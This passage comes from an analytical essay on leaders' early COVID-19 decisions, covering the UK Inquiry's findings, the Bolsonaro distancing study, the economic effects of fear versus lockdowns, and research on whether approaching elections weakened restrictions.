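| Date | Adviser and setting | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Whitty, in private | If restrictions start too early, they may have to last longer than people can endure |
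| 2 March | Whitty, at COBR | Measures to delay the virus will work best if they do not start too early |
| 5 March | Whitty, at a meeting with officials | There is no need yet to ban mass gatherings or close schools widely |
| 9 March | Whitty, at COBR | Isolating whole households and shielding the vulnerable can wait |
| 9 March | Whitty, at a press conference | If the government goes too early, people will tire and the measures will be hard to sustain |
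| 12 March | Vallance, at a press conference | People get fed up with restrictions, so the government cannot impose them time and again |

The argument was that people would put up with restrictions for only a limited time, so that time should cover the peak of the epidemic, when restrictions would prevent the most infections. A government that started a month too early would lose the public's cooperation just as the hospitals filled. At the COBR meeting of 12 March, Vallance added that if Britain suppressed the virus completely, it would probably come back later in the year, when the health service would already be under more pressure. The advisers wanted a lower and later peak, and did not think the epidemic could be stopped altogether.

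The plan depended on knowing how far away the peak was. On 12 March Vallance estimated that Britain had 5,000 to 10,000 cases and was four weeks behind Italy. If Britain was missing infections at the European rate, it had at least 15,000. With infections doubling every three days, a government that acts a week too late faces about five times as many, while acting a week too early adds a week of restrictions. Acting late may not even shorten the restrictions, because a larger epidemic takes longer to bring back down. Whitty was right that both errors do harm, but in March 2020 acting too late was far more harmful.

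It is also unclear who was responsible for the idea that people would tire of restrictions, known as behavioural fatigue. SAGE had a sub-group of behavioural scientists, SPI-B, but the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street had their own behavioural teams. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, cites the advice on fatigue as an example of the fragmented approach and lack of accountability that sometimes resulted from this arrangement. The idea needed good evidence because it predicted how long people would obey rules they had never lived under, and because it helped to set the date of the lockdown.

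Johnson used his own judgment as well as the advice he received. He says Whitty's talk on 28 February convinced him that such trade-offs were political and that only elected politicians could settle them. On 12 March he acted on that view. Hancock told COBR that the health service's telephone line would not be ready until Monday to advise people with mild symptoms to stay at home, and that waiting would make no material difference to the epidemic. Johnson thought it wiser to begin at once, and the government issued the advice that afternoon.

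Johnson also says he could see a problem with the plan. In the graphs shown to COBR that day, 11 days before the lockdown, the proposed measures did not seem to lower the peak enough to save the health service, but the accompanying paper warned against anything much tougher. He writes that many of those present were starting to suspect that tougher measures might be needed.

### What the Inquiry found

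Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, published her report on these decisions in November 2025. She summarised the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". In her view, governments had their warning and should have moved faster once scientific advisers learned that the virus was causing far more serious illness in China than the official figures showed, and that it had spread beyond China.

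Much of this evidence supports Johnson's claim that he was mistaken. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that too little testing and poor surveillance hid the spread of the virus from decision-makers, and that the Department of Health and Social Care gave misleading assurances about how ready the country was. Those assurances help explain why Johnson called the country "extremely well prepared", since he was repeating what the department had told him. The findings don't establish whether anyone in the department knew the assurances were misleading.

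All four governments of the United Kingdom failed in the same way, which is the most useful finding for judging motives. The Scottish National Party governed Scotland, Labour governed Wales, and rival parties shared power in Northern Ireland. These three governments had different voters from Johnson's and no reason to protect his reputation. If he had held back mainly to serve himself, at least one of them might have been expected to take a different approach in February, but none did.

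The shared failure is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the devolved governments drew on the same scientific advice as Johnson, and the Inquiry criticised them for relying too much on the British government to lead. Governments that depend on the same advice and leadership would tend to make the same mistake whatever their motives. The failure does show that a government could be slow to act in February 2020 without Johnson's particular reasons.

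Hallett concludes that by the middle of March the governments had no choice but to lock down, because of their own earlier acts and omissions. Had they brought in the measures of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. They also failed to plan for a lockdown or for how to leave one. She found many of the same failings again in the autumn of 2020, and called that inexcusable because by then scientists understood the virus and the second wave had long been predictable.

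### The estimate of 23,000 lives

Most of the argument over the report has been about the 23,000 lives that an earlier lockdown might have saved. The 48% reduction in deaths behind that figure comes from evidence by Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and from an academic paper by Knock and colleagues. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 itself by subtracting the model's estimate of deaths from the actual total. Since 23,000 is 48% of about 48,000, the model implies that roughly 25,000 people in England would still have died by 1 July 2020.

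In February 2026 Britain's statistics regulator objected to how the Inquiry had presented the figure. *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19*, a letter from Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, makes two complaints about the Inquiry's executive summary. The summary stated that modelling "has established" the reduction, a far stronger claim than any model can support. It also misdescribed the scenario. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the lockdown and the 16 March voluntary measures a week earlier. In the modelled scenario for England, the advice to avoid contact therefore came on about 9 March and the order to stay at home on about 16 March.

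Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted the first complaint in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He agreed that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the full report says more cautiously that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He did not think the second complaint changed anything, because Hallett had based her finding about timing on all the evidence and had used the model only to illustrate it.

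Her finding may well stand, but Connah passes over the second complaint too quickly. The model estimated that running the whole response a week late caused 23,000 deaths, but anyone who reads the summary will conclude that the late stay-at-home order alone caused them. The order presumably accounts for fewer of those deaths, and the 48% figure does not show how many.

Heneghan and Jefferson, who call the figure speculative, add in *The Covid Inquiry's Modelling Problem* (Trust the Evidence) that mobility data and surveys suggest people were already keeping their distance before the lockdown. If so, some of the effect attributed to the lockdown would have happened without it.

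By a rough calculation, moving the whole response forward by a week would have cut infections about fivefold, and deaths by around 80%, if infections had been doubling every three days until the government acted. With a doubling time of six days, the cut would still have been about 55%. The model's 48% is lower than either. The rough estimates are too high because they assume that nobody changed their behaviour until the government told them to, an assumption that Heneghan and Jefferson reject. Humpherson said explicitly that he was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions about timing.

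### Johnson's reply

Johnson answered the report in the Daily Mail within days. Dawn's *Ex-PM Johnson hits back at ‘incoherent’ UK Covid report* (2025) reports that he remained full of regret for what his government got wrong, but called the report "muddled" and "incoherent", partly because Hallett described the lockdowns as both devastating and necessary. He complained that she had not said where the virus came from or whether the lockdowns were worthwhile. He added that acting earlier would have meant contradicting the scientific advice about exhausting the public's patience.

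The charge of incoherence is weak, because a measure can be both devastating and necessary. Hallett explains that lockdown became necessary because the governments had let the chance to use milder measures pass. It is fair to ask whether the lockdowns were worth it, and Johnson had asked this in his witness statement, where he also called the first lockdown "absolutely essential".

His point about the advice is much stronger. Whitty and Vallance did warn him repeatedly against imposing restrictions too early, and if he had overruled them in the first week of March, he would have had to explain why he knew better than the country's leading experts on epidemics. But this defence covers only the timing of restrictions. Nobody advised him in February against buying protective equipment or building up testing, and Hallett's "lost month" refers largely to that kind of preparation.

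### Whether the economy was the real reason

Johnson worried openly about the economy from the start. He had learned from BSE what a scare could do to an industry, and at Greenwich he warned against needless economic damage. Summing up the Cabinet discussion of 14 February, he said the virus could have a large impact on the economy and that the country needed to be ready for it. One of his private secretaries reportedly wrote in a notebook that overreaction would do the biggest damage. If that was Johnson's view, he had already expressed it to an audience at Greenwich.

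This differs from the motive that people attribute to Trump, who talked about share prices and the election together and reportedly wanted to dismiss an official whose warning upset investors. Johnson's remarks were about trade, industry and the cost of panic, which any prime minister ought to consider. The closest thing to a political calculation in these minutes comes from Hancock, who told the Cabinet on 14 February that public confidence in the government's handling had risen over the previous three weeks, and on 11 March that its approach had rightly won praise. Ministers had noticed that staying calm was popular, and this probably did not make them more willing to change course.

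Some decisions that look economically motivated also had scientific backing. Britain kept its flights from China when other countries were cutting theirs, which suited a government committed to free trade. But when ministers discussed suspending those flights on 14 February, Whitty advised against it, and Johnson plainly liked the advice. According to the modelling Whitty cited, Britain acting alone would delay the virus by five days at most, while the whole European Union acting together would delay it by two to four weeks.

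He probably found it easier to believe than the opposite. He writes that the lockdown went against all his "personal and political instincts", so he was likely to question a case for restrictions more closely than a case for waiting. His concern for the economy probably affected how much evidence he wanted before he would believe that this scare, unlike BSE, was real. It need not have made him hide what he knew.

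## The case that calm messages were right, and what they cost

Trump said he wanted to prevent a panic, and Johnson feared that overreaction would do more damage than the virus. Their argument could be a good one whatever other motives they had. Some of the harm in an epidemic comes from what frightened people do, and a head of government can frighten more people than almost anyone else in the country.

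### The harm that alarm can do

Shops hold little spare stock. If enough households expect the shelves to empty, they buy early and the shelves do empty, and people who cannot afford to buy ahead go without. Similarly, if everyone with a cough goes to an emergency department, they take staff away from the seriously ill and infect one another in the waiting room. Hancock had a practical worry of this sort on 12 March, when he wanted to wait for the telephone line.

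Firms also cancel orders and lay off workers when they expect trouble, and if the trouble never comes, they have done so for nothing. A leader's words carry more weight than other people's because investors treat them as a clue to what the government knows and will do next. In February nobody could be sure that a large epidemic was coming, so a defender of calm could argue that alarm was certain to hurt the economy and might not do any good.

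The argument about share prices is weaker than it looks, because a share price is an estimate of future profits and a correct warning mostly brings forward a fall that would have come anyway. Anyone who buys shares because of false reassurance loses the money that the seller saves. Alarm does real harm in the market only when prices fall further than the bad news justifies. Also, most of the Dow's two-day fall in late February came before Messonnier spoke.

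The rest of the argument supports some calm messages much better than others. In October 1918, as a deadly flu spread west across the United States, the mayor of Cincinnati told citizens, "There is no epidemic here," and explained that the city's restrictions were meant to prevent one. *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2022) quotes both him and Omaha's health commissioner, who said that conditions in his city were much less serious than in the east and banned public gatherings to keep them that way. The commissioner added that he would rather be blamed for too much caution than be responsible for a single death.

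Both men calmly told people what to do. Trump's statement that the virus would disappear implied that people didn't need to do anything. Johnson's statement of 3 March falls between the two, since he told people to expect more cases and also to carry on with business as usual.

Hoarding and crowded hospitals are good reasons to give instructions early and calmly, but they justify understating the danger only if people cannot hear the truth without panicking.

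### Whether people panic

Sociologists who study disasters mostly think that people can handle alarming information without panicking. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argue in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that the public rarely panics, in the sense of fleeing or grabbing things with no thought for others. They think officials' fear of panic is often the bigger problem, because it leads officials to withhold information that people need. Kathleen Tierney made a related point about the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when fear of looting drew the authorities in New Orleans away from rescue work.

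Much of this research concerns fires, floods and earthquakes, where people can see the danger and safely help a neighbour. In an epidemic, helping a neighbour may spread the disease, and people have weeks to worry and stock up. The research is evidence that a stampede is unlikely, but it is a poor guide to whether people will hoard.

The defenders of calm were right that worried people would empty the shelves. In March 2020 shoppers in many countries stripped supermarkets of toilet paper and other basics. *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* cites work by Baker and colleagues in which American spending rose early in the pandemic, possibly because of stockpiling, and then fell sharply in late March. That pattern does not show how selfish anyone was, since millions of households each buying a little extra would also produce it.

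In Britain and the United States, people stockpiled after weeks of reassurance, so the reassurance had at best postponed the rush. Postponing it may have made it worse. If every household wants two extra weeks of supplies and they all buy them in the same week, demand that week is three times normal. If they spread the purchases over eight weeks, demand rises by only a quarter. A government that wanted to avoid empty shelves in March therefore had some reason to tell people in early February to buy a few extra things each week. That advice might have set off a rush of its own, but suppliers would at least have had longer to restock before families had to stay at home.

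Fear in 1918 mostly made people cautious. A survey of Cincinnati's schools that December found 32% of pupils absent, most of them healthy children whose parents had kept them at home. In Spokane people bought parlour games and magazines. When Minneapolis announced its closures, residents rushed out to enjoy the places that were about to shut, which was bad for infection control but hardly suggests terror.

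### What Bolsonaro's speeches did

If reassurance does little to prevent panic, its main harm is that it discourages caution. That harm is hard to measure because leaders tend to speak when cases are rising and people are reacting to many things at once. Brazil offers a better test than most countries because its president, Jair Bolsonaro, attacked social distancing while state governors were ordering it, and his support varied widely between towns.

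*More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2021) used newspaper front pages, Google searches and Twitter activity to identify the two moments when Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro's message reached the most people. On 15 March he joined a street demonstration, where he took selfies and bumped fists with supporters. On the night of 24 March he gave an address that every television and radio station had to carry. Bolsonaro, who was 65, said that the country should return to normal and that with his "history of athleticism" the disease would be a "little flu" for him.

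The researchers measured distancing with location data from about 60 million phones, roughly a quarter of the devices in Brazil. The data showed the daily share of phones in each of 3,975 municipalities that stayed within 450 metres of home. The researchers counted a municipality as pro-government if Bolsonaro's share of the first-round vote in 2018 was above the median for its state, and compared the two groups in the ten days before and after each event. Comparing places within the same state matters because the states set most of the restrictions. The researchers also allowed for poor or rural places changing differently from the rest.

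Before the events, distancing followed similar trends in the two groups of municipalities. Afterwards, it fell by about 1.1 percentage points in pro-government municipalities relative to the others, and the gap lasted for at least a week. In-person card purchases also rose there, while online purchases did not change, so at least some of the extra outings were to shops. Bolsonaro gave other official addresses in the same period without attacking distancing, and these did not have the same effect. Evidently, a presidential address alone was not enough to send his supporters outdoors.

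An effect of 1.1 points is small next to the overall change, since the average share of phones staying near home rose from 25% in February to 53% in the first half of April. But the comparison is between two mixed populations. Bolsonaro's vote share was only about 14 points higher in the pro-government municipalities than in the others. Ajzenman and colleagues also estimate that each extra point of vote share went with about 0.08 points less distancing. Extending that line from a town with none of his voters to a town with no one else gives

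0.08 × 100 = 8 points.

No such towns exist, and the relationship may not be linear, but 8 points is probably a better estimate than 1.1 of how strongly his own voters responded.

The method measures only the gap between the two groups, which would also have widened if Bolsonaro's opponents had reacted to the speeches by staying at home more, so the data cannot show how much distancing fell nationwide. In the 2021 paper's model, new infections nationwide are 9.2% higher ten days after such an event than without it, but the model assumes that only his supporters changed their behaviour.

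The direct evidence on illness is thin as well. Reported cases in pro-government places rose about six days after the events, which fits the disease's incubation period. But Brazil was testing very few people, and 95% of the daily municipal counts were zero. The abstract of the journal version, *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2023), keeps the results on distancing and spending but omits those on cases.

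Bolsonaro also went further than Trump or Johnson usually did by urging people to go out, against his own health minister's advice. A leader who only sounded too cheerful may have done less damage.

### Fear, legal orders and the fall in trade

The card data from Brazil offer some support for playing the virus down to protect the economy, since the president's supporters did go back to the shops for a few days. Whether this could work for longer depends on why customers were staying away.

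*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used phone records to track customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses between March and mid-May 2020. Visits fell by about 60%. A spreading virus would both frighten customers and prompt officials to order people to stay at home, so a simple comparison of counties before and after their orders, which suggests that the orders cut visits by more than half, is misleading.

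Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses within the same commuting zone, a group of counties that forms one local economy, when only some of those counties were under an order. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, next door in Iowa, never were. By this comparison, the orders account for only 7 of the 60 percentage points.

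After accounting for lockdown orders, NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* (2020) attributes most of the remaining fall in visits to businesses to people's own decisions. Several findings suggest that fear of infection drove those decisions. Visits began to fall before most of the orders came in, and fell further where more people had died. Customers also moved from busy shops to quiet ones. In mid-April, visits were down 70% at the largest fifth of businesses in each industry and 45% at the smallest fifth. Lifting the orders did little to bring customers back, as visits fell about 8% when an order began and rose about 5% when it ended.

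Goolsbee and Syverson also looked for a rush to the shops in the week before an order took effect, and found none. This is evidence against the fear that announcing restrictions sets off a panic, although weekly counts of visits could miss a rush that lasted one afternoon and don't measure how much each customer bought.

The 7-point figure may miss part of governments' influence, which matters for judging leaders' words. According to *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*, households may take a lockdown as a sign of how severe the outbreak is. People in Davenport could also hear the governor of Illinois, and if his order frightened both sides of the border equally, the comparison would miss that effect. So the 7 points measure the legal force of the orders, and governments may also have caused some of the fear behind the other 53.

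Other researchers have divided the blame differently. Gupta and colleagues attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, though Goolsbee and Syverson object that the fall may have begun before the policies did. By contrast, Rojas and colleagues, as described in *Japan's voluntary lockdown*, found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and states that had not. Later modelling in *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* puts the drop in demand due to fear at 14% in customer-facing industries at the peak, with the caveat that this figure cannot separate fear from the restrictions then in force. The exact split is unknown, and I would not put much weight on the difference between 7 and 15 or 20. There is much stronger evidence that many customers would have stayed away without any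 order.

A defender of calm messages can argue from this result that if fear did most of the damage, a leader who reduces fear protects the economy. But the fear followed the deaths. Goolsbee and Syverson estimated how much local deaths reduced visits. Applied to the whole rise in deaths, their estimate accounts for a fall in visits of about 30%, half the total fall. A leader can talk people out of being afraid of a distant disease, but probably not for long once their neighbours are dying of it, and by then the reassurance has allowed the epidemic to grow.

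Some of the fear was also useful. Syverson told Chicago Booth that people take precautions only until the trouble outweighs the benefit to themselves, and that they do not fully count the harm of infecting others. By that reasoning, even well-informed people will be less careful than they should be, and telling them the danger is small makes them even less careful.

### American cities in 1918

The phone records cover a few weeks, and a leader might reasonably worry more about lasting damage to jobs. Correia, Luck and Verner looked for such damage in the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 0.66% of the American population. Cities closed schools, theatres and churches and banned gatherings, some much sooner and for much longer than others. Western cities often acted faster because they had watched the flu arrive in the east.

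Of the 46 cities in the study, those that acted both quickly and strictly had about 50% fewer deaths at the peak than otherwise expected, and 24% to 34% fewer over the whole autumn and winter. To measure the effect on business, Correia and colleagues used weekly reports on conditions in each city from the trade journal *Bradstreet's*. They converted the reports into an index on which 100 means no disruption. Between September 1918 and February 1919, the index fell 41 points in the strict cities and 52 points in the others.

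However, the strict cities did about 5 points worse after adjustment for differences between the cities, with a 90% confidence interval from 14.7 points worse to 4.6 points better. This part of the study covered only 27 cities, so it could rule out a very large negative effect but not a moderate one. The worst end of the range is about a third of the whole decline during the pandemic.

Newspaper reports from the time help explain why the restrictions did not cost more. St. Paul closed its cinemas later than neighbouring Minneapolis did, but fear of infection had already cut their audiences by nearly half. In New York, five theatres decided to close on the same night because so few people were coming.

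The longer-term effects have been more fiercely disputed. In the first version of their paper, from March 2020, Correia, Luck and Verner found that cities with strict restrictions had done better economically after the pandemic. Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi (2020), in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth*, answered that these cities were already growing faster before it. Once they allowed for the earlier growth, the estimated effect of the restrictions was a "noisy zero", meaning that the restrictions could have substantially helped or substantially harmed employment.

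Correia, Luck and Verner (2020) replied in *Response to Lilley, Lilley, and Rinaldi (2020)*, where they disputed the 1917 population figures on which part of the criticism relied. The Census Bureau had produced these figures by extending each city's growth from 1900 to 1910 in a straight line. For Spokane, this gave a population more than 50% higher than the census found in either 1910 or 1920. Correia, Luck and Verner conceded that strict cities had grown faster between 1899 and 1909, though not between 1909 and 1914, and they called their evidence "indicative, not conclusive".

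The 2022 version controls for past population and estimates that manufacturing employment in 1919 was about 10% higher in the strict cities. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% lower to 20% higher, so it includes no effect. Lilley and colleagues were right to doubt the economic boost. The more modest claim, that restrictions did no large and lasting damage, has held up better, although it still depends on how researchers adjust for the rapid growth of the west. There was no manufacturing census between 1914 and 1919, so nobody can check directly whether the strict cities were already growing faster during the war.

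The economic case for playing down a virus depends on restrictions being very costly, and evidence from the 1918 flu offers little support for that. But this evidence applies only partly to 2020. The 1918 flu killed many working-age adults, so preventing infections did more to keep businesses running. Cities in 1918 also tended to stagger business hours, while governments in 2020 closed non-essential businesses altogether. Both differences probably made restrictions more worthwhile economically in 1918.

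### Why delay could still pay

A leader can gain from delay even when the economy does not, because people blame him for losses once he orders businesses to close. In Salt Lake City in 1918, a labour union counted 1,000 people, including 300 musicians, who were out of work for the nine weeks of the closing order. Cinemas in St. Paul lost nearly half their customers before any such order. A restaurant owner in Illinois in April 2020 might blame the governor for all of a 60-percentage-point fall in customer traffic, though the order itself accounted for 7 points.

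The losses also arrive at different times. Suppose that restrictions cost a fixed amount *C* as soon as they begin, and prevent later losses *S* that grow in proportion to the number of infections. The country gains from acting as soon as *S* is larger than *C*. A leader who gives later losses only a fraction *w* of their full weight, because they are uncertain or because voters may blame them on the virus, acts only when

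*w* × *S* > *C*.

He therefore waits until the epidemic is 1/*w* times as large as it was when he should have acted. If he gives later losses half their weight, he waits until it has doubled, and if he gives them a tenth, until it has grown tenfold. If infections double every three days, these delays last three days and about ten days. The model is simplified, and real leaders did not have accurate counts of infections, but it shows how a leader could respond to the danger, act decisively in the end, and still be disastrously late.

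Such a leader does not have to lie about the virus, but he has a reason to, because people who understood the danger during those ten days would want to know why he was waiting.

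## Whether an approaching election made leaders act less

Leaders who give too little weight to later losses wait too long to act. An approaching election encourages this, because losses after polling day can't affect the vote. If this incentive is strong, a president who faces voters in two months should be less willing to impose restrictions than one who faces them in three years or one who is constitutionally barred from running again. Countries had set their term limits and most of their election dates before the pandemic, so researchers can use both to test the idea.

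*Election Politics and Health Policy during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Murray, Parker and Wong, 2020) examines the incentives of a leader who cares only about economic output on election day. Restrictions cut output immediately, while an unchecked epidemic cuts it later, when the most people are too ill to work. The leader therefore does best with loose rules if the election comes before that peak, and with strict rules if it comes at the peak.

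Simulations from March 2020 suggested that an unchecked epidemic would last about six months. A calculating leader therefore had a reason to be lax if the election was in April, but may not have had one if it was in the autumn.

### Presidents who could run again and presidents who could not

The best-known test is Pulejo and Querubín's *Electoral Concerns Reduce Restrictive Measures During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). It covers 65 countries with term limits for the head of government, all presidential systems except Thailand. Pulejo and Querubín measured restrictions with Oxford University's Stringency Index, which scores how strict a country's rules were on a given day from 0 to 100. They averaged each country's scores from its first confirmed case to 29 May 2020. The mean across countries was 68.

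For each country they recorded whether the leader could run again and how many years remained until the next scheduled election for the top job. Neither fact is a good test alone. Leaders who have reached their term limit have more experience, which might affect how they handle an epidemic, and a country about to vote may be busy organising the vote. But if leaders were protecting their own re-election, a close election should have made a difference to those who could run and little or none to those who could not. The regression looks for that combination:

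stringency = *α* + *β*₁*R* + *β*₂*P* + *β*₃(*R* × *P*) + error

*R* is 1 if the leader can run again and 0 if not. *P* is minus the number of years to the election, so it rises towards zero as the election gets closer. The three terms after the constant then mean the following:

- *β*₁, estimated at −16.94, is the gap between the two kinds of leader when *P* is zero.
- *β*₂, estimated at 1.71, is the change in stringency for each year nearer the election when the leader cannot run.
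- *β*₃, estimated at −5.44, is how much that yearly change differs when the leader can run.

Each year closer to an election was associated with a 5.4-point drop in stringency among leaders who could run again, relative to term-limited leaders. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 9.5 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. Pulejo and Querubín describe the 5.4 points as the drop among eligible leaders alone, which is slightly wrong, because that drop is 5.44 − 1.71, or about 3.7 points a year. The other 1.7 points come from term-limited leaders, whose restrictions were a little stricter closer to an election, a difference that could easily be chance.

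With *t* years to go, the gap between an eligible leader and a term-limited one is

−16.94 + 5.44 × *t*.

| Years from first case to election | Stringency of eligible leaders compared with term-limited ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.9 points lower |
| 0.8 | 12.6 points lower |
| 2 | 6.1 points lower |
| 3 | 0.6 points lower |
| 4 | 4.8 points higher |

Trump was roughly in the second row, since the United States confirmed its first case in late January 2020 and voted in early November. The last row is odd, because a re-election motive doesn't explain why eligible leaders would be stricter than others when the vote is four years away. That result probably arises only because a straight line is a rough fit.

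### What the 17-point figure measures

Pulejo and Querubín say that countries whose leaders could run again were, on average, 17 points less strict. But in their formula, 17 points is the gap for an election held on the day of the first case, and it is the largest gap the formula can give in favour of their hypothesis. The average gap depends on how far away the elections were. For an election two years away, the formula gives a gap of about 6 points.

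They repeated the 17-point figure after the journal version came out, in an interview with Méndez Beck for the *COVID-19 Governance Series*, and illustrated it with Colombia and France. Colombia, whose president, Iván Duque, could not run again, had an average score of 76.5, while France, whose president, Emmanuel Macron, could, had an average of 58.7. But both countries were due to vote in the spring of 2022, a little over two years after their first cases. With elections that far away, the formula accounts for about 5 of the 18 points between them.

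Part of the remaining difference comes from how long each country went between its first confirmed case and its lockdown. France confirmed its first case on 24 January and locked down on 17 March, so its average includes more than seven weeks before the lockdown. Colombia's average includes fewer than three, because it confirmed its first case on 6 March and locked down on 25 March.

This weakens the example more than the overall result, because Pulejo and Querubín found no relation across the whole sample between the date of the first case and their election variables. They also measured stringency in two other ways, by the score on the day a country reached one infection per 100,000 people and by its highest score. The effects were somewhat larger, at 8.1 and 7.0 points a year.

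### Which measures leaders avoided

Leaders who were eligible for re-election and had an election coming up held back most on stay-at-home orders, limits on domestic travel and workplace closures. The approaching election had almost no effect on school closures, public event cancellations or information campaigns.

This pattern is the study's best evidence for an economic motive. A president who was merely distracted by campaigning would have neglected school closures and public information too. Pulejo and Querubín also found no sign that leaders facing re-election gave less income support or did less testing. They found weak evidence that these leaders did more contact tracing, which can slow an epidemic without closing businesses. However, measures don't divide cleanly into those that hurt the economy and those that don't, because closing schools also keeps parents from work.

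The result holds up under most of the obvious checks. Pulejo and Querubín tested whether 48 characteristics of the countries and their leaders, including income, democracy, ideology and links with China, could explain it. Only the leader's winning margin at the last election was related to their key variable, and two or three such relationships would be expected by chance. The effect also doesn't depend on any single country.

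Pulejo and Querubín compare 65 countries that differ in many ways nobody has measured. They write in their introduction that re-election concerns can explain up to 24% of the variation in the stringency of COVID-19 restrictions. That figure matches only the result for the highest stringency score each country reached, among the 50 countries with a two-term limit. For the main measure in the full sample, the regression explains 13% of the variation.

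According to its abstract, the journal version, *Electoral concerns reduce restrictive measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2021), uses the term limits of leaders in presidential systems. The finding is therefore not direct evidence about Johnson or any other prime minister without a term limit.

The Stringency Index measures restrictions, not what leaders said about the virus. A leader who held back restrictions to protect his re-election would also have had a reason to play down the virus, but the index cannot show whether he did. Most of the period studied, which ran to 29 May, came after the middle of March, when Trump and Johnson had already changed their tone. In the United States and Brazil, most restrictions were not nationwide, so the scores largely reflect what governors did and provide little evidence about the two presidents whose reassurances people discuss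 most. Leaving out these two countries and four others like them made little difference to the result.

### Prime ministers and governors

Murray and colleagues' study is broader because it includes prime ministers. It compares 143 countries. Those with an election for national leader due within six months of their first case scored 14 to 17 points lower than those with one due 6 to 18 months after it. For elections due within three months, the difference was 21 to 27 points. There was no clear difference for elections more than six months away.

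Trump faced re-election more than nine months after the first American case. For elections 9 to 12 months away, Murray and colleagues estimate a difference of between zero and 5 points, too small to distinguish from no difference. Pulejo and Querubín's linear estimate is almost 13 points at the same distance. The two studies compare different groups of leaders, so both could be right, but a case against Trump that cites only the larger estimate would be incomplete.

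The large effect for very close elections may also be partly an artefact of how the scores were averaged. Murray and colleagues averaged most countries' scores over six months, but stopped at election day if the election came sooner. Suppose two countries have no restrictions for four weeks and then hold the index at 80. If one votes after eight weeks, it averages 40, while the other averages 68 over 26 weeks. The country with the early election looks laxer even though their policies are identical. Real restrictions also eased over the summer, which has the opposite effect because it lowers the six-month averages. The size of the bias is therefore hard to guess.

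The classification of some countries is also doubtful. Murray and colleagues count South Korea and Iran among those with an executive election within six months, but both were electing parliaments, not presidents.

American governors are easier to compare in one respect, because they share a country and a federal government. Eleven of them were up for election in November 2020. Their states scored 2 to 3 points lower than the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The governor's party mattered more, with Republican-led states scoring almost 6 points lower than Democratic-led ones.

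Niepelt and Gonzalez-Eiras (2022), in *The Political Economy of Early COVID-19 Interventions in US States*, also found that party mattered, but that the proximity of elections played an important role too, which they took as a sign that politicians were thinking of their careers. According to a later summary by the economist Daryna Grechyna, policies were stricter where elections were near. A politician who wants to be re-elected can try to look competent in an emergency as well as protect the economy.

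### Easing the rules before a vote

In *Elections and Policies*, Grechyna (2023) calls the findings of Pulejo and Querubín and of Niepelt and Gonzalez-Eiras contradictory and tries to reconcile them. She studied 54 countries that held an election in the year after 11 March 2020, following each one over time so that lasting differences between countries could not distort the result. She compared each week's Stringency Index with its level in the last week before the vote, adjusting for the general trend in restrictions and for recent deaths.

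Restrictions loosened as the vote approached. The index was about 15 points higher 35 weeks before an election than in the final week, 10 points higher at 25 weeks and 5 points higher at five weeks. As a check, Grechyna assigned the same election dates to 54 similar countries that had not held elections and found no such pattern. Economic support for households did not change before elections.

The easing was concentrated in poorer countries, where the index was 6.9 points higher before the election than after it. In richer countries the difference was close to zero (6.9 − 8.5 = −1.6). The effect was also weaker in countries with stronger democracies and in those where more people say that others can be trusted. This evidence suggests that elections did little to loosen restrictions in countries like Britain or New Zealand.

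Leaders in the poorer countries who relaxed lockdowns before a vote may have had reasons besides winning it. Grechyna points out that these countries had younger populations and weaker health systems, so a long lockdown suited them less and relaxing it may have been the better policy for their people. Some of the elections in her study are also poor tests of the electoral motive. Iceland's president, for instance, has a largely ceremonial job and did not run the country's response to the virus.

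*Elections and policies* (Grechyna 2024), the published version of the study, extends it to elections held up to the end of 2022. It finds the easing only in the first half of the pandemic, mainly in rules on workplaces, gatherings and public events. Pulejo and Querubín had found almost no effect on public events, but both studies find an effect on workplace rules, the measure with the most obvious economic cost.

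The studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they cover different stages of the pandemic. Niepelt and Gonzalez-Eiras looked at early interventions, while most of the elections in Grechyna's sample came months after the first lockdowns, so she was mainly measuring how quickly governments lifted restrictions. The same politician can gain from acting firmly at the start and from reopening before the vote.

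Poland's government acted quickly at first, then relaxed its measures before a presidential election. The vote was set for 10 May 2020. In *Multi-player electoral engineering and COVID-19 in the polish presidential elections in 2020*, Flis and Kaminski (2022) describe a fast and decisive response, after which President Andrzej Duda's ratings rose well above the 50% he needed to win in the first round. The ratings were expected to fall as people tired of the lockdown, and the government spent almost two months trying to hold the election on time. The opposition blocked it, and the vote moved to 28 June. *Balancing public health and civil liberties in times of pandemic* reports that the health ministry cancelled most of the restrictions in the few weeks before the new date, even though infections had not fallen substantially.

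Georgia's government faced the choice later, when infections were spreading again before a parliamentary election on 31 October 2020. *The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia* reports that the government hesitated to reimpose large-scale restrictions, and quotes the prime minister saying in October that "the political process comes first". Some officials admitted that the campaign had hurt efforts to contain the virus.

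None of this evidence covers the first weeks, when leaders were deciding whether to alarm people at all. The only evidence for that period is individual cases, and many of the best-known ones fit the hypothesis badly.

### Six governments in early 2020

| Country | Next national election, as seen in early 2020 | Could the head of government run again? |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Congress in 2021, presidency in 2024 | No |
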